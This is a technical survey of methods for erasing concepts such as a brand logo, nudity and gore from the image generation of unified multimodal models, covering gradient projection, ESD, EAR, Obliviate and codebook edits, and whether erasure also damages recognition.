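Training changes a model's weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures its errors on a task. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. Let $L_e$ be an erasure loss that falls as the model stops drawing the concept, and $L_r$ the recognition loss, with gradients $g_e$ and $g_r$. An erasure step of size $s$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - s\,g_e$. If the step is small,

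$$L_r(\theta - s\,g_e) - L_r(\theta) \approx -s\, g_e \cdot g_r$$

When the dot product is negative, the recognition loss rises and the model gets worse at recognising things. When it is zero, the recognition loss changes by at most an amount proportional to $s^2$.

Take a model with two weights, $g_e = (3,4)$ and $g_r = (-1,0)$. The dot product is $-3$, so the step raises the recognition loss by about $3s$ while lowering the erasure loss by about $25s$. A standard remedy is to remove the part of the step that conflicts with recognition:

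$$g_e' = g_e - \frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r = (3,4) - (3,0) = (0,4)$$

The new step leaves the recognition loss unchanged to first order, because $(0,4)\cdot(-1,0)=0$. It lowers the erasure loss by $(3,4)\cdot(0,4)\,s = 16s$, which is 64 per cent of the $25s$ reduction from the original step. In general, projection keeps a share of $1-\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed this projection for training one network on several tasks at once.

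Erasure becomes difficult when the two gradients lie along the same line. With $g_e = (3,0)$ and the same $g_r$, projection leaves $(0,0)$, so no erasure happens. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves more generally that, for small steps along any direction where forgetting and retention conflict significantly, an update that improves one must worsen the other.

Even a well-projected step can increase the recognition loss if it is too large, because gradients change as the weights move. If the recognition loss has a curvature of 5 along the second weight, the step $(0,4)$, scaled by $s$, adds $\tfrac12 \times 5 \times (4s)^2 = 40s^2$. With $s = 0.1$ the increase is 0.4, more than the first-order harm of 0.3 that the projection removed. With $s = 0.01$ it is 0.004, but ten such steps in the same direction add up to 0.4 unless the editor recalculates the gradients along the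 way. Yu and colleagues expect the worst errors when conflicting gradients, high curvature and a large difference in gradient size occur together.

The average loss can also stay the same while the loss on individual images changes. Suppose the gradient $(-1,0)$ is the average of two photographs' gradients, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. The projected step then lowers the loss on the first photograph by about $8s$ and raises it on the second by the same amount. The editor would see no change in the average, though the model might no longer recognise the can in the second photograph.

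Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, ran into a version of this problem when restoring a model's performance on examples closely related to those it had been made to forget. They used projection to hold the average loss on the forgotten examples steady. The average held, but the model's accuracy on those examples climbed, as its loss fell almost to zero on some and rose on others. They got better results by also penalising changes in how the losses were distributed.

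Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* that a safe step must be orthogonal to the gradient of every retained example, not just to their average. For a unified model, the retained examples would include every image it should still recognise, though in practice Zhou and colleagues estimate these gradient directions from a small batch. They also measure orthogonality in the optimiser's geometry, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step. For example, a step of $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to a recognition gradient of $(1,1)$, but if the optimiser doubles the step's first component, the dot product is no longer zero.

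### Measured conflict between the two tasks

How much the gradients conflict in real unified models is still unclear. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured them on Janus-Pro while training it on pairs of better and worse answers and images. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the cosine between the recognition and generation gradients averaged -0.0001 and stayed around zero in every layer, so the gradients were almost orthogonal. On these figures, an editor would lose practically nothing by using projection.

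The generation gradient was about 14 times as large as the recognition gradient, mainly because an image has 576 tokens and a text answer only 30 to 100. With equal weights, recognition contributed only about 7 per cent of the combined gradient. Someone editing a model who simply adds an erasure loss over image tokens to a recognition loss over text may face the same imbalance, and could need to give recognition much more weight.

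Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layers*, found more conflict than Rao and Rachuri did, including in the same 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. They measured it separately in 16 groups of consecutive image tokens. In Janus-Pro the average cosine was -0.11 for the first quarter of the tokens, which fix the layout, and -0.01 for the last quarter, which add texture. In Show-o, a model that reads and draws images with the same token vocabulary, the figures were -0.18 and -0.02. Conflict was strongest in the deep layers and almost absent in the middle ones. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over the whole image, and part from the different training losses.

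Projection would keep 82 per cent of a step's progress even at the strongest conflict in *Beyond Layers*, a cosine of -0.42. But these gradients are for learning to draw, and an erasure method that undoes this learning moves roughly the opposite way, which reverses the sign of the cosine. To first order, unlearning to draw should therefore help recognition where the tasks conflict in training and harm it where they cooperate. The measurements are also averages over ordinary images, and drawing and recognising one logo could share much more than drawing and recognising do in general.

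Low conflict may be the wrong target. The same team tested this in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They trained small transformers, with 3 to 7 million parameters, to produce a five-by-five grid of colours from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Removing all the conflict changed the combined score by only -0.002, while runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.037. However, these models had very little conflict to remove. The stronger evidence is that, across 63 training configurations, conflict measured early in training barely predicted the final balance between the tasks, while a measure of how varied the model's internal representations were tracked it much better. Anyone editing a model should therefore test recognition directly rather than rely on a cosine that indicates low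 conflict.

### Where to edit

Some weights take no part in answering questions about a photograph, so changing them by any amount cannot harm recognition. The recognition gradient on these weights is exactly zero, which removes the first-order problems described above. How much an editor can achieve by changing only these weights depends on the model's design.

| Design | Weights used only to generate | What remains if an editor changes only these | Main risk of editing shared weights |
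|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Liquid | Decoder from tokens to pixels | Nearly everything, including the choice of image tokens for the logo | The same weights read and write image tokens, so recognition may suffer directly |
| Janus-Pro | Image head, image-token adaptor, decoder | The language model's processing of the prompt and of the image so far | Loss of the logo's name, its description or similar brands |
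| BAGEL | Generation expert, VAE | The understanding expert's representation of the prompt | The same, since this expert also reads photographs |
| Ovis-U1, BLIP3-o, OmniGen2 | Diffusion head and its connecting parts | The signal that the backbone computes from the prompt | The same |

Recognition and generation are hardest to separate in Chameleon and Liquid. The transformer has already chosen the tokens for a red can with white script by the time the decoder starts work. If only the decoder were changed, anyone with a copy of the original could restore it. Robust erasure would therefore have to change the transformer, which also handles recognition.

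Janus-Pro's generation-only parts are small, but the model first learned to draw common objects by training them while its language model stayed fixed. This suggests that editing the adaptors and image head could remove a good deal of drawing ability. It also suggests that someone could restore that ability by retraining those parts, since the untouched language model would still contain what it had learned about the logo.

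BAGEL and the models with diffusion heads have far more generation-only weights, and an editor could plausibly remove the logo's appearance from those weights. But the backbone would still turn the words "Coca-Cola" into the same internal signal as before, and a description of the can into a different signal, which the edited weights may not have been trained to ignore.

Editing the backbone could erase a concept under many wordings at once, because they are all processed there before image generation begins. It also risks damaging the model's ability to recognise the concept, which matters to a moderator but perhaps not to a private person who wants to be forgotten.

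A network can have separate layers for text and images without separating recognition from generation. *Uni-X* (2025) separates the two modalities at both ends of the network and shares the middle layers, to reduce conflict between them. The model presumably uses the same image layers to recognise an image as to generate one, so editing those layers would be no safer for recognition than editing the shared ones.

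### Whether learning one task helps the other

If recognition relies on features that a model learned by generating images, erasing those features could damage recognition. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested how the two tasks affect each other during training. They started from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and used no pretrained image encoder, so the model learned everything it knew about images from their training. They compared three designs. The first sends text and all images through the same weights, the second has a separate branch for all images, and the third has a separate branch only for images being generated, much like BAGEL.

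The table lists scores for models trained on one task, then for a model trained on both. The recognition column covers tests of perception and spatial reasoning. HPSv3 estimates how much people would like an image. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Design | Recognition | Drawing: GenEval 2 | Drawing: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 60.7 → 61.8 | 51.2 → 51.0 | 7.05 → 5.92 |
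| Separate branch for all images | 59.5 → 57.5 | 57.6 → 63.5 | 7.72 → 7.97 |
| Separate branch for drawn images | 62.4 (both tasks) | 64.0 (both tasks) | 7.90 (both tasks) |

In the fully shared model, learning to draw slightly improved recognition. Wu, Diao and colleagues found that the model's internal features had become more useful for separating objects and judging depth, especially in the early and middle layers. In Chameleon-like models, an edit that targets drawing might therefore weaken features that recognition uses. The third design avoided the losses seen in the other two, so competition between the tasks is not inevitable, and a BAGEL-like model looks like a better candidate for generation-only erasure. However, the study provides no direct evidence about removing an ability from a finished model, and recognition may need drawing only while certain features develop.

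*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* is more encouraging for erasure. Its experiments on real photographs fixed the amount of training data for one task and added up to four times as much for the other. Extra recognition data clearly improved generation, while extra generation data made little difference to recognition. If generation depends on recognition more than recognition depends on generation, it is easier to erase a concept from generation alone than from recognition alone.

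Their coloured-block experiments complicate this picture. Models trained to draw a colour or shape, but not to recognise it, could not name it at first. They then learned to recognise it considerably faster than models that had never been trained on it. Learning to draw it had evidently left something in the weights that helped recognition. An edit that removed this shared material could make recognition more fragile, even if ordinary tests showed no loss.

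Model developers also have reason to bring the two tasks closer together. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, found that tuning BAGEL on either task alone weakened the other, and that mixing the two kinds of data brought almost no gain. Both abilities improved much more when they made recognition part of generation. Their model drafts an image, compares it with the prompt, writes an instruction to correct any mistakes, and draws again. Training on this loop raised its score on a test of following detailed prompts from 0.37 to 0.69, and its accuracy in judging whether an image matched its prompt from 61 to 73 per cent.

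Such a loop would apply the Bayes argument within a single model. If an editor erased the Coca-Cola logo from the generation expert only, the understanding expert could still detect that the can in the draft had no logo and write an instruction describing the missing white script. The next draft might then show the logo, depending on how much of its appearance the edit had removed from the generation expert. Ye and colleagues tested the loop only on an unedited model.

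## Experiments that erase concepts from image generation in unified models

Researchers can now make a unified model almost stop drawing a famous logo when the prompt names the brand. Nudity is harder to remove, and gore is harder still. Researchers have rarely, if ever, shown an edited model a photograph of the erased concept and asked what it is, so it is mostly unknown whether these models still recognise the concept.

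### ESD, the diffusion method that later work adapts

The main methods for unified models start from ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. ESD takes two copies of a trained diffusion model and keeps one of them frozen. Given a partly noisy image $x_t$, the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with a prompt for the concept, $c$, and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the prompt. ESD reverses this effect to get a target for the other copy, which Shakibania and colleagues write as

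$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the frozen weights and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one number in the frozen copy's prediction is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "Coca-Cola logo". With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$. Training changes the second copy until it predicts about -0.1 with "Coca-Cola logo", so the prompt now steers the image away from the logo.

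Newer methods have outperformed ESD on diffusion models. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, for example, CeFlune beat ESD on Stable Diffusion 3 both at erasing concepts and at keeping other images close to their prompts. ESD's training target is still used because it requires only the model and a prompt.

ESD's training target applies only when the prompt asks for the concept, so ESD mainly teaches a model to steer away from the concept when given such a prompt. Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of erasure, and this is the weaker one. The methods that adapt ESD to unified models also train on prompts that ask for the concept.

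### Why ESD fails when a model draws token by token

Fan and colleagues first applied ESD fairly directly to Janus-Pro, using image tokens at random positions. Parts of the images became incoherent, and the erasure barely extended beyond the word used in training, so "naked" could still produce nude images after they erased "nudity".

Fan and colleagues attribute this to the language model. In Stable Diffusion, they say, steering away from one word also weakens many related words, whereas a language model separates their meanings more finely. But they also argue that a language model ties a concept more tightly to its synonyms than CLIP does, which should make an erasure spread further. Their experiments do not show which effect matters more.

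Shakibania and colleagues found a problem specific to autoregressive models. A diffusion model can make its predictions for a concept and for an empty prompt from the same noisy image, but an autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens it has already generated. If it generates one picture for "Coca-Cola logo" and another for the empty prompt, the 300th token might fall in the middle of a can in the first and a tree in the second. Subtracting one prediction from the other then mostly measures the difference between a can and a tree. When the researchers trained Liquid on such mismatched predictions, its pictures broke down well before the logo disappeared.

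A single token also contains much less information than a diffusion step. One ESD update covers the whole image at one stage of noise removal, while predicting one image token covers a single patch, and most patches do not show the logo. Shakibania and colleagues saw no erasure in the first 40 training steps when they updated Liquid on isolated tokens, but the logo began to disappear within 20 steps when they used every token in the image.

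Steering methods, which don't change the model's weights, are no easier to transfer. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) normally waits a few steps before steering away from a concept, so that the picture's layout can form first. An autoregressive model draws the top-left corner first, so waiting would leave that corner unprotected. Shakibania and colleagues removed the delay and tried more than 100 settings. On Janus-Pro, their version reduced the share of images containing the Coca-Cola logo only from 88 to 59 per cent, and on one set of prompts it increased nudity from 14 to 20 per cent.

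*VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with LlamaGen, which generates images token by token but cannot answer questions about images. SLD lowered a score for similarity to Van Gogh's style only from 27.0 to 26.6. The paper also notes that many diffusion methods edit cross-attention layers, which LlamaGen does not have.

### EAR: matching windows of tokens

Fan and colleagues designed their method, EAR, to avoid training on single patches. It begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept. If the concept is churches, one prompt might ask for a church on a hill and the other for a bare hill under the same sky. Several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the pairs. Janus-Pro then generates an image from each prompt, and a classifier discards the pair if it finds no church in the first image or finds one in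 the second.

A frozen copy of Janus-Pro now processes the prompt without the church, while the copy being edited processes the prompt with it. For each image token $t$, both copies compute an internal vector $h_t$, from which the model predicts the next patch. EAR adds up the squared distances between these vectors over a window $W$ of consecutive tokens:

$$L_W = \sum_{t \in W} \left\lVert h_t^{\text{edited}} - h_t^{\text{replacement}} \right\rVert^2$$

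Training reduces this loss, so that a prompt for a church produces the internal signals that a prompt for a bare hill would. Fan and colleagues also describe their ideal goal as a version of ESD's reversal that uses the replacement prompt instead of the empty one.

EAR ignores any window where $L_W$ is below 0.05. The two copies already agree there, probably because the patches show something both prompts share, such as the sky. Updating the weights for these patches would risk damaging the model without helping to erase churches. When Fan and colleagues switched the threshold off, pictures for unrelated prompts got worse.

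The best window length depended on the concept. It was 24 tokens for Van Gogh's style, 48 for churches and 100 for nudity, or roughly one, two and four rows of Janus-Pro's 24 by 24 grid of patches. Fan and colleagues suggest that concepts covering more patches need longer windows, and that styles need shorter ones. The second rule seems to have been added to fit the Van Gogh result, since a painter's style covers the whole picture and by the first rule should need a long window.

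They trained for only 50 steps and changed five layers of the language model. Changing four layers was not enough to erase the concepts, while changing eight or ten harmed unrelated pictures. Janus-Pro also uses all of these layers to process photographs when it answers questions, so changing them can affect recognition as well as drawing.

| Erased concept | Images that show it | Share removed | FID after erasure (25.4 before) |
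|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% → 24.8% | 57% | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% → 11% | 89% | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% → 8% | 92% | 32.3 |

The average removal rate is 79 per cent, but the three tests were not equally hard. The test prompts for churches and Van Gogh name the concept, while the 1,539 nudity prompts, which come from another dataset, often only hint at it. The nudity test is therefore the better measure of how EAR handles indirect requests. In that test, EAR removed just over half the offending images, and FID doubled (lower is better). The weak result may be partly due to the training data, because Fan and colleagues took the nudity pairs from an existing collection and did not check them by generating the images.

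Some images count as safe for reasons unrelated to erasure. For many of the nudity prompts, Janus-Pro generated much the same picture before and after the edit, with blue sky above and a dark shape below. The prompt "pure eroguro!" had this effect, apparently because the model could not interpret it. A detector finds no nudity in such pictures, but these prompts cannot test erasure because the unedited model did not produce nudity either.

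### Obliviate: one shared picture and every token

Shakibania and colleagues' method, Obliviate, keeps ESD's target and fixes the mismatch between pictures. A frozen copy of the model first draws a complete image for the prompt "Coca-Cola logo". The software then goes through this image and, at every position, computes two predictions of the next token, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. Both predictions follow the same patches, $\hat{x}_{<k}$, so any difference between them comes from the prompt. At position $k$ the target is

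$$z_{\text{tgt}}^{(k)} = z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)\big)$$

Each $z$ is a list of scores, one for every token in the image vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

In this example, the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model is halfway through drawing a can. The scores below are invented, and $\eta$ is 2, the value Shakibania and colleagues used for Liquid.

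| Next patch | Score with "Coca-Cola logo" | Score with empty prompt | Target score | Probability before erasure | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White script on red | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 × (2 − 1) = −1 | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Plain red | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 × (1 − 1) = 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Plain blue | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 9.0% | 24.5% |

The prompt raised the score of the white script only, so the target lowers only that score. Plain red remains about 2.7 times as likely as plain blue. At a position where the prompt makes no difference, such as a patch of sky, the target is the same as the original prediction.

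The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the edited copy's probabilities $p$ are from the target probabilities. At the start of training, $p$ equals the original probabilities, and the loss for this token is

$$\sum_i p_{\text{tgt},i}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{tgt},i}}{p_i} = 0.090\ln\frac{0.090}{0.665} + 0.665\ln\frac{0.665}{0.245} + 0.245\ln\frac{0.245}{0.090} \approx 0.73$$

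The loss is zero when the two distributions match. Obliviate averages it over every token in the image, and an image has 576 tokens in Janus-Pro and 1,024 in Liquid.

A simpler loss, cross-entropy, would train the model to give all the probability to plain red, even though plain blue is just as free of the logo. Shakibania and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the KL loss when erasing nudity from Liquid. The two losses erased it about equally well, but FID rose from 14.2 to 23.2 with cross-entropy and only to 15.4 with the KL loss.

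They left the original weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to existing layers. In Janus-Pro, they did not train the encoder that reads photographs, its adaptor or the text head. But they trained low-rank adapters throughout the language model, so the edit still changes how the model processes a photograph.

### What Obliviate removed from each model

Shakibania and colleagues tested Obliviate on Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen, a version of the unified model Emu3 that its developers tuned for image generation. The table gives the concept detection rate before and after erasure. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of prompts designed to get around erasure or safety measures.

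| Concept and prompt set | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 45.82% → 3.73% | 45.91% → 4.97% | 62.08% → 18.11% |
| Nudity, I2P | 17.83% → 5.26% | 7.73% → 1.18% | 14.39% → 5.15% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 91.58% → 3.15% | 82.10% → 11.57% | 55.79% → 1.05% |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 20.30% → 2.80% | 23.80% → 1.30% | 18.70% → 1.00% |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 87.65% → 39.06% | 86.94% → 56.78% | 94.74% → 77.83% |
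| Coca-Cola logo | 94.60% → 5.22% | 98.74% → 4.14% | 87.77% → 0.18% |

The Coca-Cola results are the strongest. The 0.18 per cent on Janus-Pro is one image out of 556 prompts. Other images did not get worse, with FID at 12.4 before the edit and 11.8 after it. Shakibania and colleagues think their loss works well on logos because many slightly different tokens can produce the same red-and-white pattern. Training against one exact token would leave the similar ones available, whereas Obliviate lowers the probability of all of them together.

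Obliviate clearly reduced nudity too, but on one set of prompts for Janus-Pro it barely beat negative prompting, a much simpler method. Negative prompting leaves the weights unchanged and steers each prediction away from a chosen concept, such as "nudity", as the model generates an image. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, it left nudity in 18.5 per cent of Janus-Pro's images, compared with 18.1 per cent for Obliviate. Obliviate did much better on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, leaving nudity in 1 per cent of images against 19 per cent with negative prompting. Anyone who downloads the model can switch negative prompting off, which is a good reason to prefer editing the weights even where the scores are nearly equal.

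The gore results are poor, especially on Janus-Pro, where more than three quarters of the images still counted as gory. Every other method that Shakibania and colleagues tried on Janus-Pro did worse, leaving between 85 and 91 per cent. They do not explain why gore remains, but one possible reason is that blood, wounds and horror scenes can look very different from one another. The classifier also flags other kinds of inappropriate content, so some of the remaining cases may be disturbing pictures without any gore.

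Obliviate also weakened Van Gogh's style in all three models, as measured by a similarity score. The score fell from 24.5 to 20.5 on Liquid, 27.3 to 22.9 on Emu3-Gen and 25.7 to 21.1 on Janus-Pro. On Emu3-Gen, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better. For the fine-tuning, the researchers inserted the concept's name into harmless prompts and trained the model to draw the original, harmless picture.

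### How EAR did in the retest

Shakibania and colleagues also ran EAR on Janus-Pro. For nudity, they used the edited model that Fan and colleagues had released. Its erasure held up fairly well, and on MMA-Diffusion it did marginally better than Obliviate, with 0.8 per cent against 1.0. But the edited model was bad at drawing everything else, with an FID of 31.63 compared with 12.39 for the original model and 12.31 after Obliviate. In the printed examples, its pictures are monotonous and often stray from the prompt. Fan and colleagues had already found that FID doubled on a different set of pictures, so the damage is well supported.

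EAR also weakened Van Gogh's style about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, lowering the similarity score from 25.7 to 22.6, but it had little effect on the Coca-Cola logo or gore. The logo still appeared in 85.61 per cent of images, down from 87.77 per cent, and gore in 88.06 per cent, down from 94.74 per cent. These figures deserve more caution, because Shakibania and colleagues had to train those versions themselves and EAR needs a suitable window length and dataset for each concept. Someone with more experience of the method might have got better results. Finding those settings for every new concept is still a practical disadvantage, since Obliviate needs only a short prompt.

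### The wording used for the erasure

Even with Obliviate, the choice of prompt made a large difference. Shakibania and colleagues erased the Coca-Cola logo far more effectively with the plain phrase "Coca-Cola logo" than with a long description of white calligraphic script on a red background, which also included the brand name. After they erased with the description, the logo still appeared in 19.6 per cent of Janus-Pro's images, 54.5 per cent of Liquid's and 91.2 per cent of Emu3-Gen's.

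For nudity, the longer prompt, which listed several related expressions such as "naked body" and "exposed genitals", worked better. On Emu3-Gen, the average detection rate was 4.8 per cent after erasure with the list and 27.8 per cent with the single word "nudity". This fits the earlier finding about "nudity" and "naked". A broad concept seems to need several wordings, while a brand has one name that nearly everybody uses.

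It also limits what we can conclude from the Coca-Cola scores. The 56 prompts in the original benchmark all contain the brand name, and so do the printed examples of the 500 prompts that Shakibania and colleagues added. The scores therefore show that Obliviate almost completely stopped the model from drawing the logo when the prompt names the brand, but Shakibania and colleagues did not test whether an edited model still draws it from a description that leaves the name out. Erasure with a description carried over badly to requests by name, so we can't assume that erasure with a name carries over well to descriptions.

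### Which judge counts the logos

No standard classifier for logos exists, so Shakibania and colleagues asked three open vision-language models whether each picture showed the Coca-Cola logo, and took the majority answer. They then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Janus-Pro | Majority of three open models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.77% | 64.03% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.19% | 7.73% |
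| EAR | 85.61% | 59.89% |
| Obliviate | 0.18% | 1.08% |

Obliviate ranks first with either judge, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 32 percentage points to less than 7 when Gemini is the judge. Of the three open models, Qwen2.5-VL flagged the fewest logos, which the researchers attribute to its weaker understanding of images. But its figures for the first three rows were also the closest to Gemini's, so the other two open models may have flagged logos that weren't there.

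### What the experiments show about recognition

Fan and colleagues reported no recognition test for EAR, so their scores do not measure whether Janus-Pro can still recognise a church after erasure.

Shakibania and colleagues measured recognition in an experiment on erasing several concepts at once. They trained separate adapters to remove ImageNet classes from Janus-Pro, then merged the adapters. The classes included the tench (a freshwater fish), the French horn, the garbage truck and the parachute.

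| Classes erased | Average detection rate of erased classes |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 12.20% |
| 4 | 25.05% |
| 5 | 47.56% |

Erasure weakened steadily as the number of classes to erase grew, and with five the model drew an erased class in almost half of the images that should have lacked it. The score on GenEval, which tests whether a model can draw simple arrangements of objects, fell from 79.38 before erasure to about 74 or 75 after it. Accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, barely changed, going from 87.83 per cent to about 87.5 per cent.

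The POPE result is encouraging but limited. Obliviate changed the language model that Janus-Pro uses both to recognise and to generate images, which could easily have damaged recognition in general. It seems not to have done so, even though the model became slightly worse at generating images.

POPE barely tests whether a model still recognises the erased classes, because its 80 object categories do not include tenches, French horns or parachutes, and a garbage truck would count only as a truck. Janus-Pro could have lost all ability to recognise a tench and still scored 87.5.

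The paper and its appendix contain no other test of recognition, whether for the ImageNet classes or for nudity, gore and the Coca-Cola logo. They also give no POPE score for Liquid, where the risk is greater because the model uses the same image tokens to process photographs and to generate images. Lowering the probability of a logo's tokens could therefore interfere more directly with recognising the logo. Emu3-Gen would be a poor choice for testing recognition because its developers had already tuned it for image generation alone.

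The missing experiment would take little work, because ImageNet has labelled photographs of every class and Shakibania and colleagues have published their code. A researcher could erase the tench from Janus-Pro, show the edited model several dozen photographs of tenches, and ask it to name the fish. If it answered as well as the original model did, this would be the first direct evidence that generation-only erasure can work in a unified model. If it began to call them carp, the erasure would also have removed some of what the model uses to recognise a tench.

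### Erasing with the help of the model's own recognition

According to the Bayes argument, recognition threatens erasure because a model that can identify a concept may help someone draw it again. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) instead uses recognition to support erasure. A unified model draws pictures for a set of risky prompts and identifies which pictures are harmful, so no human has to label them. It also rewrites each prompt that led to a harmful picture, changing as little as possible, and draws a safe version.

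The method then edits the codebook, the table that holds a vector for every image token. For each pair of pictures, the software looks up the vectors of the harmful and the safe tokens and subtracts one set from the other. Averaging over many pairs should cancel differences in the background and leave what the harmful pictures have in common. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of this difference. If the columns of $V_k$ are those directions, the new codebook is

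$$W_{\text{new}} = W(I - V_k V_k^{\top})$$

The edit removes the component along the harmful directions from every token in the codebook. In two dimensions, if the harmful direction were $(1,0)$, a vector of $(3,2)$ would become $(0,2)$. This also makes ordinary pictures worse, and the average CLIP score for harmless prompts fell from 30.5 to 26.1. A second stage therefore retrains the codebook on safe pictures, but only in directions at right angles to the harmful ones, which brought the score back to 30.2.

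Repeating both stages reduced the share of sexual images from 12.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent after the first round, 4.6 per cent after the second and 4.1 per cent after the third. Further rounds made no real difference. Three rounds worked slightly better than using all of the same data at once, which left 4.7 per cent.

The model was reasonably accurate at labelling its own pictures. On 500 images, its labels matched human labels 83 per cent of the time for sexual content, 91 per cent for violence, 89 per cent for self-harm and 78 per cent for shocking content. Specialised detectors did worse in every category. The model was less reliable on subtler material, where using human labels lowered the rate of hateful images from 12 to 10 per cent and of images related to fraud from 17 to 14 per cent.

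Safety improved moderately. On the larger Janus-Pro, the share of sexual images fell from 9 to 5 per cent, violent images from 32 to 18 and shocking images from 47 to 28. The figures were similar for three other unified models, VILA-U, Emu3 and OmniMamba. Many violent images still appeared, as they did with Obliviate, though the prompts differ too much to compare the results directly.

This study also tests recognition with MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures. The smaller Janus-Pro scored 29.1 before the edit and 29.0 after it. That is weak evidence that the model can still recognise harmful content, because MMMU doesn't ask about it. Most of the questions are also multiple choice, so guessing alone would score in the low or middle twenties.

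For Janus-Pro, though, the design is the stronger argument. The model processes photographs through SigLIP and uses the codebook only to generate images, so changing the codebook should not affect its answers about photographs. Emu3 lacks this protection because it uses the same image tokens for both tasks, and the reported MMMU comparison covers only a Janus model.

In the same comparison, the researchers adapted a method originally meant to stop models from describing things that are not in a picture. This method edits the shared weights of the language model itself. It lowered MMMU from 29.1 to 26.7 and GenEval from 0.64 to 0.54, and it removed less sexual content than the codebook edit. The damage to recognition therefore depends on how the language model is edited, even though Obliviate's POPE score stayed steady.

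In an open model, though, a codebook edit is as easy to undo as a decoder edit, because anyone with the original release could restore the old codebook.

### Designs that these experiments leave out

Work on other autoregressive generators is growing, but much of it cannot show how erasure affects recognition. Han and colleagues, for example, used LlamaGen, which generates images but cannot recognise what is in them. They trained it on pairs of pictures, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and raised the probability of the second relative to the first. Training collapsed when they summed the effect over all the tokens in an image, so they used the average instead. Their method removed Van Gogh's style and cut the number of nude body parts by 82.9 per cent, but it sometimes harmed neighbouring concepts. After they erased the dog, a classifier recognised other requested objects in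 only 64 per cent of images, compared with 97 per cent after they erased the car.

*ScaleErasure* (2026) and *SACE* (2026) cover generators that draw a coarse version of the whole picture first and then add detail at increasing resolution. Most unified models do not work this way. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for both diffusion and autoregressive generators that removes the concept from the model's internal representation of the prompt during image generation. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is steering rather than erasure in the strict sense.

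As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have erased a concept from BAGEL or Show-o. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) tested BAGEL's safety without erasing anything. BAGEL scored 82 per cent for safety on image requests involving private information but only 30 per cent on those involving physical or mental harm, so it produces many unsafe outputs that erasure could target. Erasure is less pressing for Chameleon because Meta released it without image output. The tested model most similar to Chameleon is Liquid, which uses Chameleon's image tokens.

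The most important gap is the lack of experiments on BAGEL. BAGEL has a separate set of weights for drawing, and it draws by removing noise from the whole image, the process ESD was designed for. A researcher could apply an ESD-style target to the generation expert alone, leaving unchanged all the weights that the model uses to answer questions about photographs. This would preserve recognition by design and show how much of the ability to draw a concept can be removed without editing the shared weights.

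## Experiments that change knowledge on one side and test the other

Several research teams have added or altered knowledge in a unified model through one of its abilities, recognition or generation, and then tested the other. These experiments didn't erase knowledge, but they help to show whether the two abilities rely on the same stored knowledge. If they do, erasing a logo from generation is likely to damage recognition too. In most of the experiments, the change mostly did not carry over to the other ability.

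### The same question in words and in pictures

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what unified models can answer in text with what they can draw, before any editing. It uses GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions, each with one version to answer in text and another to answer with an image. For example, one question asks which animal is common in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the paired prompt asks for an image of that animal. Neither version names the mouse. GPT-5-mini judges both answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 92 per cent of a sample of 200.

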